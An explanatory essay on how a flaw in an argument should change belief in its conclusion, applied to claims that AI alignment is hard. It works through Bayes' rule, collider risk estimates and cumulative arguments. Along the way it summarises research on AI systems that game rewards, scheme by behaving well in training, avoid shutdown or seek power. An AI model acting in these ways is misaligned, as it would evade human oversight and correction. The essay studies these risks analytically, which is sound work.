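# Confidence in an Argument and Confidence in Its Conclusion: How to Weigh Claims that AI Alignment Is Hard

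## Arguments, conclusions and degrees of belief

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers do not write out a modern system's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they run the system on a task, score what it does with a numerical reward, and adjust it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The system can score highly without achieving the intended aim. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a system that its designers meant to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded for points. It learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning.

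Some researchers expect failures of this general kind, in far more capable systems, to threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Such outcomes are usually called existential risks. Opinions differ widely about how large the risk is. Bales and colleagues report that a small, vocal group considers extinction the default result of advanced AI, that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and that others doubt the risk is anywhere near that large. Because these systems do not exist yet, people rely heavily on arguments, and critics have found faults in many of them. How much a fault in an argument should lower belief in its conclusion is first a question of logic and probability.

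### A refutation and two readers

The argument that capable AI systems will seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more money, more computers and a guarantee of staying switched on. So a wide range of systems might try to get these things, and might get them at humanity's expense.

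In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a room on the left, a room on the right, and permanent shutdown. Each room has several positions the agent can move among, while shutdown has only one. If every position is given a reward and the rewards are shuffled in all possible ways, then under most shuffles an agent that maximises its reward does better by entering a room, because the rooms have more places where a large reward can land. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the agents would also tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

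In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges the conclusions people draw from the theorem, not the theorem itself. The case for catastrophe requires many agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own, and this does not follow from the fact that power is useful. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals too, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. The shuffling of values is also suspect. Shuffling the values of someone who helps an old lady across the road may produce someone who robs her, but this hardly shows that the helper was close to becoming a criminal. And if we replace the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same theorem favours entering the network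 and staying there. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do.

Suppose two people read Thorstad's paper and find no mistake in it. One lowers her estimate of the risk from AI, and the other keeps the same estimate as before. Has either of them reasoned badly?

Real readers divide in much this way. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) attacks a related argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. The argument holds that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Turner, who by then regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, wrote that without this argument the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". One commenter agreed with the core point and called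 the post the best write-up of it so far on that forum. A second commenter also agreed that the fairly mild training Turner was discussing would probably not produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. This commenter did not find 5% very reassuring and still judged the overall risk from misaligned AI to be substantial.

### Valid arguments, sound arguments and true conclusions

A deductive argument is meant to guarantee its conclusion. It is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it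 is not sound because the premises are false.

A more relevant example from the encyclopedia is this argument: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. While he was pope, both premises and the conclusion were true. The argument is still invalid, because the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion: basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball. So an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and someone who found the flaw in this one would have learned nothing about who was pope.

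"This argument is bad" and "this conclusion is false" are separate claims, and each needs its own support. Inferring the second from the first is a mistake called the argument from fallacy. It has the same form as reasoning that if it is raining then the street is wet, and it is not raining, so the street is dry. The street could still be wet for another reason, such as someone using a hose.

Thorstad does not make this mistake. Thorstad mainly alleges that the argument is invalid, because the theorem can be true without catastrophe following from it, and concludes only that leading arguments fail to establish the claim they need. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney described an earlier version of this critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and another critique by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow as primarily negative, since they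 find a lack of support for the claim about power but do not set out a full case against it. Tarsney then built a different argument for part of the same conclusion. It makes fewer assumptions about an agent's goals and surroundings than the theorems do, and it supports a modest version of the claim, that power is useful for most goals but this fact often predicts little about what a particular agent will do. Tarsney argues that it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Turner, too, denied offering any positive argument that alignment is easy.

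The rule against arguing from fallacy forbids concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it fails, but it doesn't settle whether a reader should become less confident in the claim, or by how much. Validity doesn't settle this either, because an argument is either valid or not, and hardly anybody in this debate claims a proof. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible. An argument can fail as a deduction and still be a decent reason to think its conclusion more likely, just as seeing a hundred black ravens in a row supports the prediction that the next one will be black without guaranteeing it.

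### Credence and Bayes' rule

The two readers need a way to talk about degrees of belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. The main constraint on credences is that they must be consistent with one another. For example, someone whose credence is 0.05 that a claim is true must have a credence of 0.95 that it is false.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The notation is P(A|B), "the probability of A given B", and when P(B) is above zero the definition is

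P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Reversing a true claim can make it false. For example, even if nearly every power-seeking system would resist being switched off, most systems that fail to switch off might just have a software fault.

When new evidence comes in, credences should change by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the Principle of Conditionalization. Drop every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the ones that remain, keeping their proportions, until they add up to 1 again. Bayes' rule is the formula for doing this, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 5% is 5 to 95, or 1:19. The rule is then

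posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are a claim's odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio, P(E|H) / P(E|not H) for evidence E and claim H, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3.

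Suppose someone's credence in a claim is 5%, and she learns something that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the claim is true in 50 and false in 950. If the evidence appears in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, 30 possibilities remain in which the claim is true and 285 in which it is false, and 30 out of 315 is about 9.5%. So evidence with a ratio of 2 almost doubles a small probability but still leaves the claim improbable.

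An argument can be treated as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is how much more probable it is that someone would come up with an argument this persuasive if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Nobody can measure that the way they can measure a medical test's error rate, so any figure is a judgement. The rule does not supply the starting credence either, and philosophers disagree about how much freedom a reasonable person has in choosing one. Some allow any consistent starting point, while others require an even spread over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. Two careful people can therefore reach different credences from the same evidence.

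With this in hand, the two readers of Thorstad look less puzzling. Say that the first began at 5%, treated the power-seeking theorem as evidence with a ratio of 2, and so arrived at 9.5%. Thorstad then persuades her that the theorem was no evidence at all, which is to say that its ratio is 1. She should undo her earlier step and go back to 5%. She should not go to zero. The second reader never relied on the theorem, perhaps because his worry was always about companies racing one another, and he has nothing to undo. Both can be reasoning well. (The sums get harder if she thinks the argument only probably flawed, or if she holds several arguments that are not independent of one another.)

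### Four claims behind "alignment is hard"

The two readers may also have different conclusions in mind. People use "alignment is hard" for at least four claims:

- Intended goals are hard to instil. Training tends to leave a system with goals other than the ones its developers meant it to have.
- Capable systems tend to seek power, in the sense of acquiring resources or influence that their overseers did not intend them to have.
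- Failures are hard to detect. A system could have the wrong goals and nobody would notice.
- Failures cannot be corrected in time. By the time people try to fix or switch off a bad system, they no longer can.

The boat that went round in circles is one piece of evidence that instilling goals is difficult. Bales and colleagues give another case, in which researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept doing so in places where there were no monsters. The reward was fine, but the goal the system learned carried over badly to a new setting. Neither case has anything to do with power. A system can have slightly wrong goals and be harmless, like Thorstad's imaginary one that cares a little too much about humans drinking green tea. Showing that wrong goals will be dangerous requires a further argument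 about how wrong they will be.

Power-seeking does not require any failure to instil goals. Bales and colleagues mention in a footnote that people might deliberately give an AI system the goal of gaining power. Training would then have worked as its developers wished, and instrumental convergence would play no part. Tarsney similarly distinguishes the claim that AI systems tend to seek power by default from the claim that this tendency is hard to remove before a system is used. Tarsney defends a version of the first claim and says it is unclear whether the second is true. Somebody could therefore accept all of Tarsney's mathematics and still expect ordinary training to deal with the tendency.

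The usual grounds for pessimism about detection are that large AI systems are difficult to interpret and that a system with bad aims would have a reason to hide them. But a well-aligned system is just as difficult to interpret, so this difficulty is a reason to think that developers would not know if something were wrong, not evidence that something is wrong. Some wrong goals are also easy to see, as with the boat, which anyone watching could tell was not trying to win.

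Whether people could correct a failure in time depends partly on the system and partly on them. They might spot a fault early but keep the system running because a pause would help a rival company or government. A fault they missed for years might still be quick to repair if it had done no lasting damage.

Turner's theorem is a good example of an argument that people use to support the wrong claim. One of Thorstad's complaints is that a result about avoiding shutdown bears mostly on whether humans could stop a system that already seeks power, and much less on whether systems will seek power in the first place. If that is right, a reader could reject the theorem as support for the claim about power-seeking and still wonder whether it lends some weight to the claim about correction. She would then have to deal with the objections about the sheep and the old lady, which also count against the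 shutdown result.

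## What a flaw in an argument implies about its conclusion

The reader who let the power-seeking theorem raise her credence from 5% to 9.5% could undo that increase once Thorstad persuaded her that the theorem was no evidence. Critics seldom persuade anyone that completely. More often, a reader thinks an argument is probably fine or probably broken, and has to decide how much to believe its conclusion while still unsure.

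Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this situation. They had in mind physics experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth, but the formula fits any claim. Let X be the claim, and let A be "the argument about X is sound", which here means that it contains no serious mistake in its theory, its model or its calculations. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of X splits into two parts:

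P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A)P(A), and the other part breaks up the same way. So

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the confidence inside the argument, or the probability that X is true if the argument has no errors. P(X) is the confidence outside the argument, which also takes into account the chance that the argument is wrong. P(X|not A) is the residual probability, or the probability that X is true if the argument fails. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), because no argument can fully include the chance that it is wrong.

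Suppose the reader now thinks there is a 70% chance that Thorstad is right about the theorem. Her inside figure is 9.5% and her residual probability is 5%, so her credence should be 0.3 × 9.5% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 6.4%.

### One chance in a billion

The formula makes little difference there, but it can make an enormous difference to very small probabilities. Suppose that experts calculate the chance of some catastrophe as one in a billion. Their work looks solid, and we put the chance of a serious mistake in it at one in a thousand. Even if they did make a mistake, the catastrophe would still be unlikely, say one in a thousand again. Then

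P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The probability of catastrophe is then about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that they had made a mistake, rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

A smaller calculated probability would barely change the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Using that number instead of one in a billion still gives an answer of about one in a million.

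Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often careful arguments fail. They cite work by Cokol and colleagues on a large database of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many faulty papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drug administrations that researchers have checked. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

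Some of these figures measure different things. Most of that 11% came from rounding and copying errors, and a rounding error rarely turns a safe experiment into a dangerous one. Under a loose definition, where any slip makes an argument unsound, unsound arguments are very common, but most of their answers are about right, so the residual probability should stay close to the calculated one. Under a strict definition, where only a fatal mistake counts, unsound arguments are rarer and the residual probability can be much further from the calculated one. Combining a high error rate from the loose definition with a high residual probability from the strict one exaggerates the risk.

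Fatal mistakes happen in serious work, though. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

### Colliders

The physics cases show how an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe, Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out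 that even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake overall, which is more than a million times the risk Dar and colleagues calculated.

In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe because the Earth had survived similar natural collisions. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if such collisions regularly destroyed planets, observers would exist only on the planets that happened to survive. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original argument's estimate.

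Ord and colleagues then considered the LHC, where the main worry was black holes. Giddings and Mangano's safety case had several layers. Black holes this small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. If that failed too, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this case, but asked how reliable it would have to be. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious mistake in the safety case was as low as 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given such a mistake would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too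 bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

The Earth's survival hardly settles who was right about the LHC, because everybody should have expected it. Even with a residual probability of 10%, the overall risk from a mistake would have been 1 in 100,000.

### Which way a mistake points

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander (2010) argues that doubt about an argument should affect confidence in its conclusion, even if a mistake could have made the number too high as easily as too low. Suppose the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight has a model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning an election, and you know nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident than the model's figure, because more than one time in a billion,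 a political scientist gets confused, a programmer leaves in a disastrous bug, or somebody at the website swaps the candidates' names.

Alexander argues that if your information turns out to be bad, you should move back towards 50%, because you would start there if you knew nothing and only good information should move you far from it. This is his reply to the objection that a bug might equally have hidden an even higher chance of winning. To test the reply, he imagines an insane person who reports that an angel has given the incumbent those same odds. Nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that the angel might as easily have guessed too low.

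Under the formula, someone who trusts the model 99% and would otherwise give the incumbent a 50% chance of winning should put that chance at about 99.5%. The chance of losing is then 1 in 200 instead of 1 in a billion. Alexander notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, and starting from 90% instead of 50% makes the chance of losing about 1 in 1,000. In general, an argument that we trust only 99% can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100, however small a probability the argument gives.

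There is an exception when the conclusion is equally probable whether or not the argument is sound. If Bob enters a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how lotteries work should not raise it. The lottery might be rigged, but we have no reason to think that anyone rigged it for Bob, so his chance is still one in a billion if the argument is flawed.

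Most probabilities in the AI debate are far larger than one in a billion, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point against people who dismiss AI risk as a case of tiny probabilities and huge stakes. When an argument gives a moderate probability and is very reliable, correcting for the chance that it is flawed barely changes the figure. Ord and colleagues give the example of 10% becoming 10.001%. Arguments about future AI systems are much less reliable than that, so the correction can still be large, for optimistic and pessimistic arguments alike. Suppose a reader gives each argument an even chance of being sound, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 10% if the argument were unsound. An argument that would make catastrophe 90% likely if it were sound should leave her at 50%, and one that would make it only 0.1% likely should leave her at about 5%, which is fifty times the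 optimist's figure.

### Doubtful premises

Many of these arguments are lists of premises rather than calculations, and a reader might agree that the conclusion follows while being a little unsure of every premise. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to explain how the uncertainty of the premises limits the uncertainty of the conclusion. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, lie lengthwise in a box 1 unit long. Their combined length is 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. The premises have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, so the chance that at least one is false is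 at most 0.3. Each extra premise adds its own uncertainty to this limit. In a valid argument the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises all being true together.

If a valid argument has six premises, each 95% probable, their uncertainties of 5% add up to 30%, so the conclusion is at least 70% probable. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 74%, but that requires an assumption about how the premises are related, which Adams's result does not. The 70% minimum can't be raised in general, because Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the full sum. With twenty premises at 95%, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

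The 70% is a floor because it counts only the cases in which all six premises are true. In the remaining cases, up to 30% of the total, at least one premise is false, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. The residual probability is how often that happens in those cases. If all six premises are true 70% of the time, the conclusion has a probability of 70% when the residual probability is zero, 85% when it is 50%, and 100% when it is 100%. Doubt about the premises therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the conclusion's probability. A critic who persuades us to lower one premise from 95% to 20% has removed the floor, since the uncertainties now add up to 105%, but has not shown that the conclusion is unlikely.

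Showing that an argument is invalid removes the floor it puts under the probability of its conclusion, whereas doubting a premise only lowers that floor. In another of Edgington's examples, Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, so Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But if the same figures are about who beats whom at tennis, nothing follows about Mary and Sue, because Mary could beat John, John beat Sue, and Sue beat Mary. Thorstad makes this kind of objection to the power-seeking theorem.

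### After someone finds the flaw

Once a reader is sure that an argument fails, P(A) is zero and her credence should equal the residual probability. With a little algebra, the formula gives the size of the drop:

P(X) − P(X|not A) = P(A) × [P(X|A) − P(X|not A)].

So a refutation should greatly change her confidence in the conclusion only if she trusted the argument and it had made a big difference to what she believed. At least three reactions to the same refutation can therefore be reasonable.

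Someone who finds a flaw in an argument may go back to the confidence she had in its conclusion before she heard the argument. If a programmer finds a bug in a model of a two-candidate election and we know nothing else about the race, we go back to giving each candidate a 50% chance. This is right when finding the flaw gives us no evidence about the conclusion, as when the bug might have turned up whoever was going to win.

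Sometimes a flawed argument is evidence against its conclusion, and a person who hears it should end up less confident than she was before. Suppose her credence in a claim is 20%, and she asks its most capable defender for the best argument. She thinks the defender would have a good one 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A good argument would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise her credence to about 43%. If she gets a bad argument instead, the likelihood ratio is one half, because a bad argument was 40% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false. Her credence should then fall to about 11%.

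She could not have planned to raise her credence if the argument was good without also planning to lower it if the argument was bad. The blog post *updating on bad arguments* explains that a credence has to equal the average of the credences one might have after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. She had a 28% chance of ending at 43% and a 72% chance of ending at 11%, which averages out at 20%.

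Psychologists study an everyday version of this. People told only that James is polite and punctual may think less of him as a candidate for a job that needs other talents. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain this as an inference from missing evidence, in which listeners assume the speaker would have mentioned anything better. The model in Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, predicts that weak evidence will backfire only when the listener expects the source to offer the strongest evidence available.

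That condition matters a great deal for AI. One bad blog post about AI risk is no reason to become less worried than before reading it, because the author may not have known the best arguments. The failure of something that able people worked on for years is more telling, but only if they would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. It isn't clear that this holds for the power-seeking theorems. Capable AI systems might be very likely to seek power in practice without anybody being able to prove it from a few assumptions about rewards. If a convincing proof was unlikely either way, not having one is weak evidence. The same goes for a failed attempt to prove that some alignment method is safe. (Advocates who settled on the conclusion first, and then went looking for arguments, raise further problems.)

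A flaw in an argument may hardly change someone's belief in its conclusion if the belief never depended on that argument. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 of them are Democrats is unwise, since one false answer could make that wrong. "At least 600" is much safer, because it would still follow if any 29 of those answers were false. Similarly, if someone fears AI because of competition between companies, learning that a theorem about rewards is wrong may hardly change her belief.

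If he was recommending the theorem to his friends last month, it probably contributed to his worry, however easy it is to say now that he never relied on it. He should therefore become at least a little less worried. To check, he can ask how much more worried he would have become if the theorem had held up. If the answer is "quite a bit", then by the same averaging rule its failure should make him less worried.

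### Where the residual probability comes from

This reasoning depends on the residual probability, which the formula does not supply. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part to estimate and admit that for the LHC we have very little idea what it should be. In the one-in-a-billion example, the overall risk is only two in a billion if the residual probability is one in a million, but it is one in ten thousand if the residual probability is one in ten.

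Alexander advises falling back on what you would have believed without the argument. That works for elections because there have been many of them, but we have no record of past civilisations that built superhuman AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to this kind of worry that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair defence of using rough numbers, but it doesn't help us choose which one to use.

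Thorstad and another philosopher, Richard Chappell, have debated almost the same question about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Part of the case for longtermism is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. If that is true, getting through the next few centuries would secure a vast future. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argued that the hypothesis doesn't need to be probable to matter, because a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if we are 99% sure of a model on which they are low.

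In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad objected that 1% is not a cautious figure for a claim that is implausible to begin with and lacks enough evidence. Thorstad invented a rival, the "time of carols", in which all future people are held captive and made to listen to Christmas carols nonstop. That would be dreadful, but Thorstad would happily give it a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>. Anyone can keep inventing such futures, and they cannot all have a 1% chance, because most of them exclude one another. A strong, specific claim about the far future should therefore start with a very small probability, and it takes evidence to raise it. The time of perils needs several strong claims to be true, including that risk will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude and then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad also warned against making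 the move repeatedly, because a case that depends on three such concessions, each at 1% even when the others are granted, has a probability of one in a million.

Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread the post, which made a point about how expected value works and used the 1% as an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable. Chappell was objecting to an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", as though this were enough to set the hypothesis aside. Chappell thought a claim could be far from proved and still be probable enough to worry about. Chappell found the carols far less credible than the time of perils. Chappell also denied that we should accept a sceptic's starting probabilities just because the other side has failed to overturn them.

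Each of them is right about a different step. We can't assign a conclusion a negligible probability just because the arguments for it are inconclusive, or a probability as high as 1% just because we can't rule it out. Thorstad's complaint also applies to Ord and colleagues, because they asked for a substantive argument from anyone who wanted a residual probability below 0.15% but gave none for a higher one.

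It can help to consider how much a conclusion requires and what evidence remains without the failed argument. The claim about the time of the carols requires one peculiar thing to happen, and there is no evidence for it. "Training will leave some AI systems with goals their developers did not intend" could come true in many ways, and already has in small cases like the boat that went round in circles, so it keeps a high probability even if the theorems fail. "Humanity will permanently lose control to such a system" requires much more. The system would have to be capable enough, its goals would have to be dangerous as well as unintended, and people would have to fail to stop it. A reader who loses her main argument for that claim has less evidence left, though still far more than she has for the claim about the carols.

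## How separate arguments add up

Someone who loses her main argument for a claim often has several weaker ones left. Philosophers of religion have long disputed whether a collection of weak arguments gives any support to its conclusion. Alasdair MacIntyre wrote in 1959 that three fallacious arguments are no better than one. Antony Flew wrote in 1966 that a failed proof of God's existence cannot even serve as a "pointer" towards its conclusion, and that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, we have no reason to think that ten can.

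In the second edition of *The Existence of God* (2004), Swinburne quotes both and disagrees. He argues that ten leaky buckets can hold water if you jam them together so that the holes in each press against solid parts of its neighbours. Two arguments that fail separately can also make a valid argument together. "All students have long hair" does not prove that Smith has long hair, and neither does "Smith is a student", but the two together do.

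Swinburne mostly discusses arguments that fall short of proof. Suppose Smith has blood on his hands, stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death, and was near the scene when somebody murdered her. None of these facts alone makes it probable that Smith did it, but all of them together might. Swinburne calls an argument P-inductive if its premises make the conclusion probable, and C-inductive if they only make it more probable than it would otherwise be. Several C-inductive arguments can combine into a P-inductive one.

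Flew is right that failed proofs seldom add up to a proof. If ten proofs each rest on a false premise, combining them doesn't make any of the premises true. But a failed proof may still be useful as evidence, depending on its likelihood ratio.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied together when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are conditionally independent given a claim H if, once we fix whether H is true, learning one tells us nothing about the other. In symbols,

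P(E₁ and E₂|H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|H),

and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the likelihood ratio of the two pieces together is the ratio of E₁ times the ratio of E₂. So, for any number of such pieces,

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3, and so on.

Two pieces of evidence can be conditionally independent even when one makes the other more likely. Yudkowsky's medical test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. If one patient in five is sick, 42% of all patients test positive. Among those who test positive once, about 56% will test positive on a second test of the same accuracy, because a larger share of them are sick. But if the two tests make their mistakes for unrelated reasons, a sick patient has a 90% chance of testing positive on the second test whatever the first one showed,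 and a healthy patient has a 30% chance. Each positive result therefore multiplies the odds of sickness by 3, the ratio of 90% to 30%. Two positive results raise the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, or the probability from 20% to about 69%.

Suppose a reader again starts at 5%, or odds of 1:19, but hears five conditionally independent arguments for the claim, each with a ratio of 2. Each argument doubles the first number in her odds, so her credence rises to 9.5%, then 17%, 30%, 46% and finally about 63%, or odds of 32:19.

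If each argument had a ratio of 1, her odds would stay at 1:19 however many she heard. Flew's buckets illustrate this case well. Her odds also stay the same when a friend repeats an argument she already knows, because she is no more likely to hear it again if the claim is true than if it is false.

The result is very sensitive to the ratios. If the five arguments had ratios of 1.5 instead of 2, she would end at 29%, and if they had ratios of 3, she would end at 93%. Few people could tell a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 3 by how persuasive an argument feels.

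She also has to count the arguments on the other side, which have ratios below 1. In *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, the blogger exapologist (2007) accuses some defenders of religion of leaving these out. Even if fine-tuning, religious experience and the rest raised the probability of God's existence to 90%, adding the evidence of pointless suffering, religious diversity and so on might bring it back to 50%. The opposing evidence would then have a combined ratio of one ninth. The blogger concludes that a cumulative case does no better than its arguments do individually. A commenter called this too strong, because a cumulative case might show that the evidence is nearly balanced when any single argument would have made it look lopsided.

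When pieces of evidence are not conditionally independent, the general way to combine them is the chain rule, which gives each new fact a ratio that takes the earlier facts as known. Secular Frontier's *Basic Structure of My Evidential Arguments* (2012) uses it to work out whether facts that each favour a hypothesis also favour it together. Suppose a certain burglar always leaves exactly one of a house's two windows open, choosing either equally often. When the burglar hasn't visited, the owner leaves each window open a quarter of the time, independently. Finding either window open, considered alone, has a ratio of 2 in favour of the burglar. Finding both open, however, rules the burglar out. More commonly, arguments overlap, and the later ones deserve smaller ratios than they would get alone.

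### Robustness in science

Scientists often trust a result more when they have reached it in several ways, and they call such a result robust. Biologists who study predators and prey, for example, use mathematical models that leave out most of what animals do. The prey in a model might never hide or learn. If the model gives an interesting result, biologists may find it hard to tell whether it comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

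In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a basic biological assumption but simplify different things, an approach Schupbach discusses in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Many such models yield the Volterra principle, by which a poison that kills both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators than before.

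William Wimsatt made the idea more precise in 1981. If n methods each mislead us with probability p, independently of one another, then the probability that they all mislead us is pⁿ. Three such methods that each mislead us 20% of the time will all mislead us at once only 0.8% of the time.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models could not be independent, because Levins required them to share an assumption. They also doubted that agreement among models is evidence at all. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, anything they all implied would be true. But all of them may be false, and it is unclear why agreement among false models should be evidence about real animals. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, reports their view that such agreement is a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg replied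 that a robust theorem can have some support without direct evidence, once we are clear about its content. According to *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021), agreement can also be evidence when the models' simplifications cover the whole range of possibilities. For example, if a result holds whether the prey's birth rate rises, falls or stays constant, we don't need to know which is true of real prey.

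Schupbach answers that a new line of evidence counts when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed grains of pollen moving in water. Their unusual size and shape might have been the cause, so he tried other kinds of pollen, and they moved too. A vital force in living matter might also have been the cause, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those moved as well. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. In 1905 Einstein explained all these results as the effect of moving molecules in the liquid.

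Brown's experiments were far from independent. They shared nearly everything, including the water, so a fault in one would probably have been a fault in the others. Each still added evidence because it changed the one thing that a rival explanation depended on.

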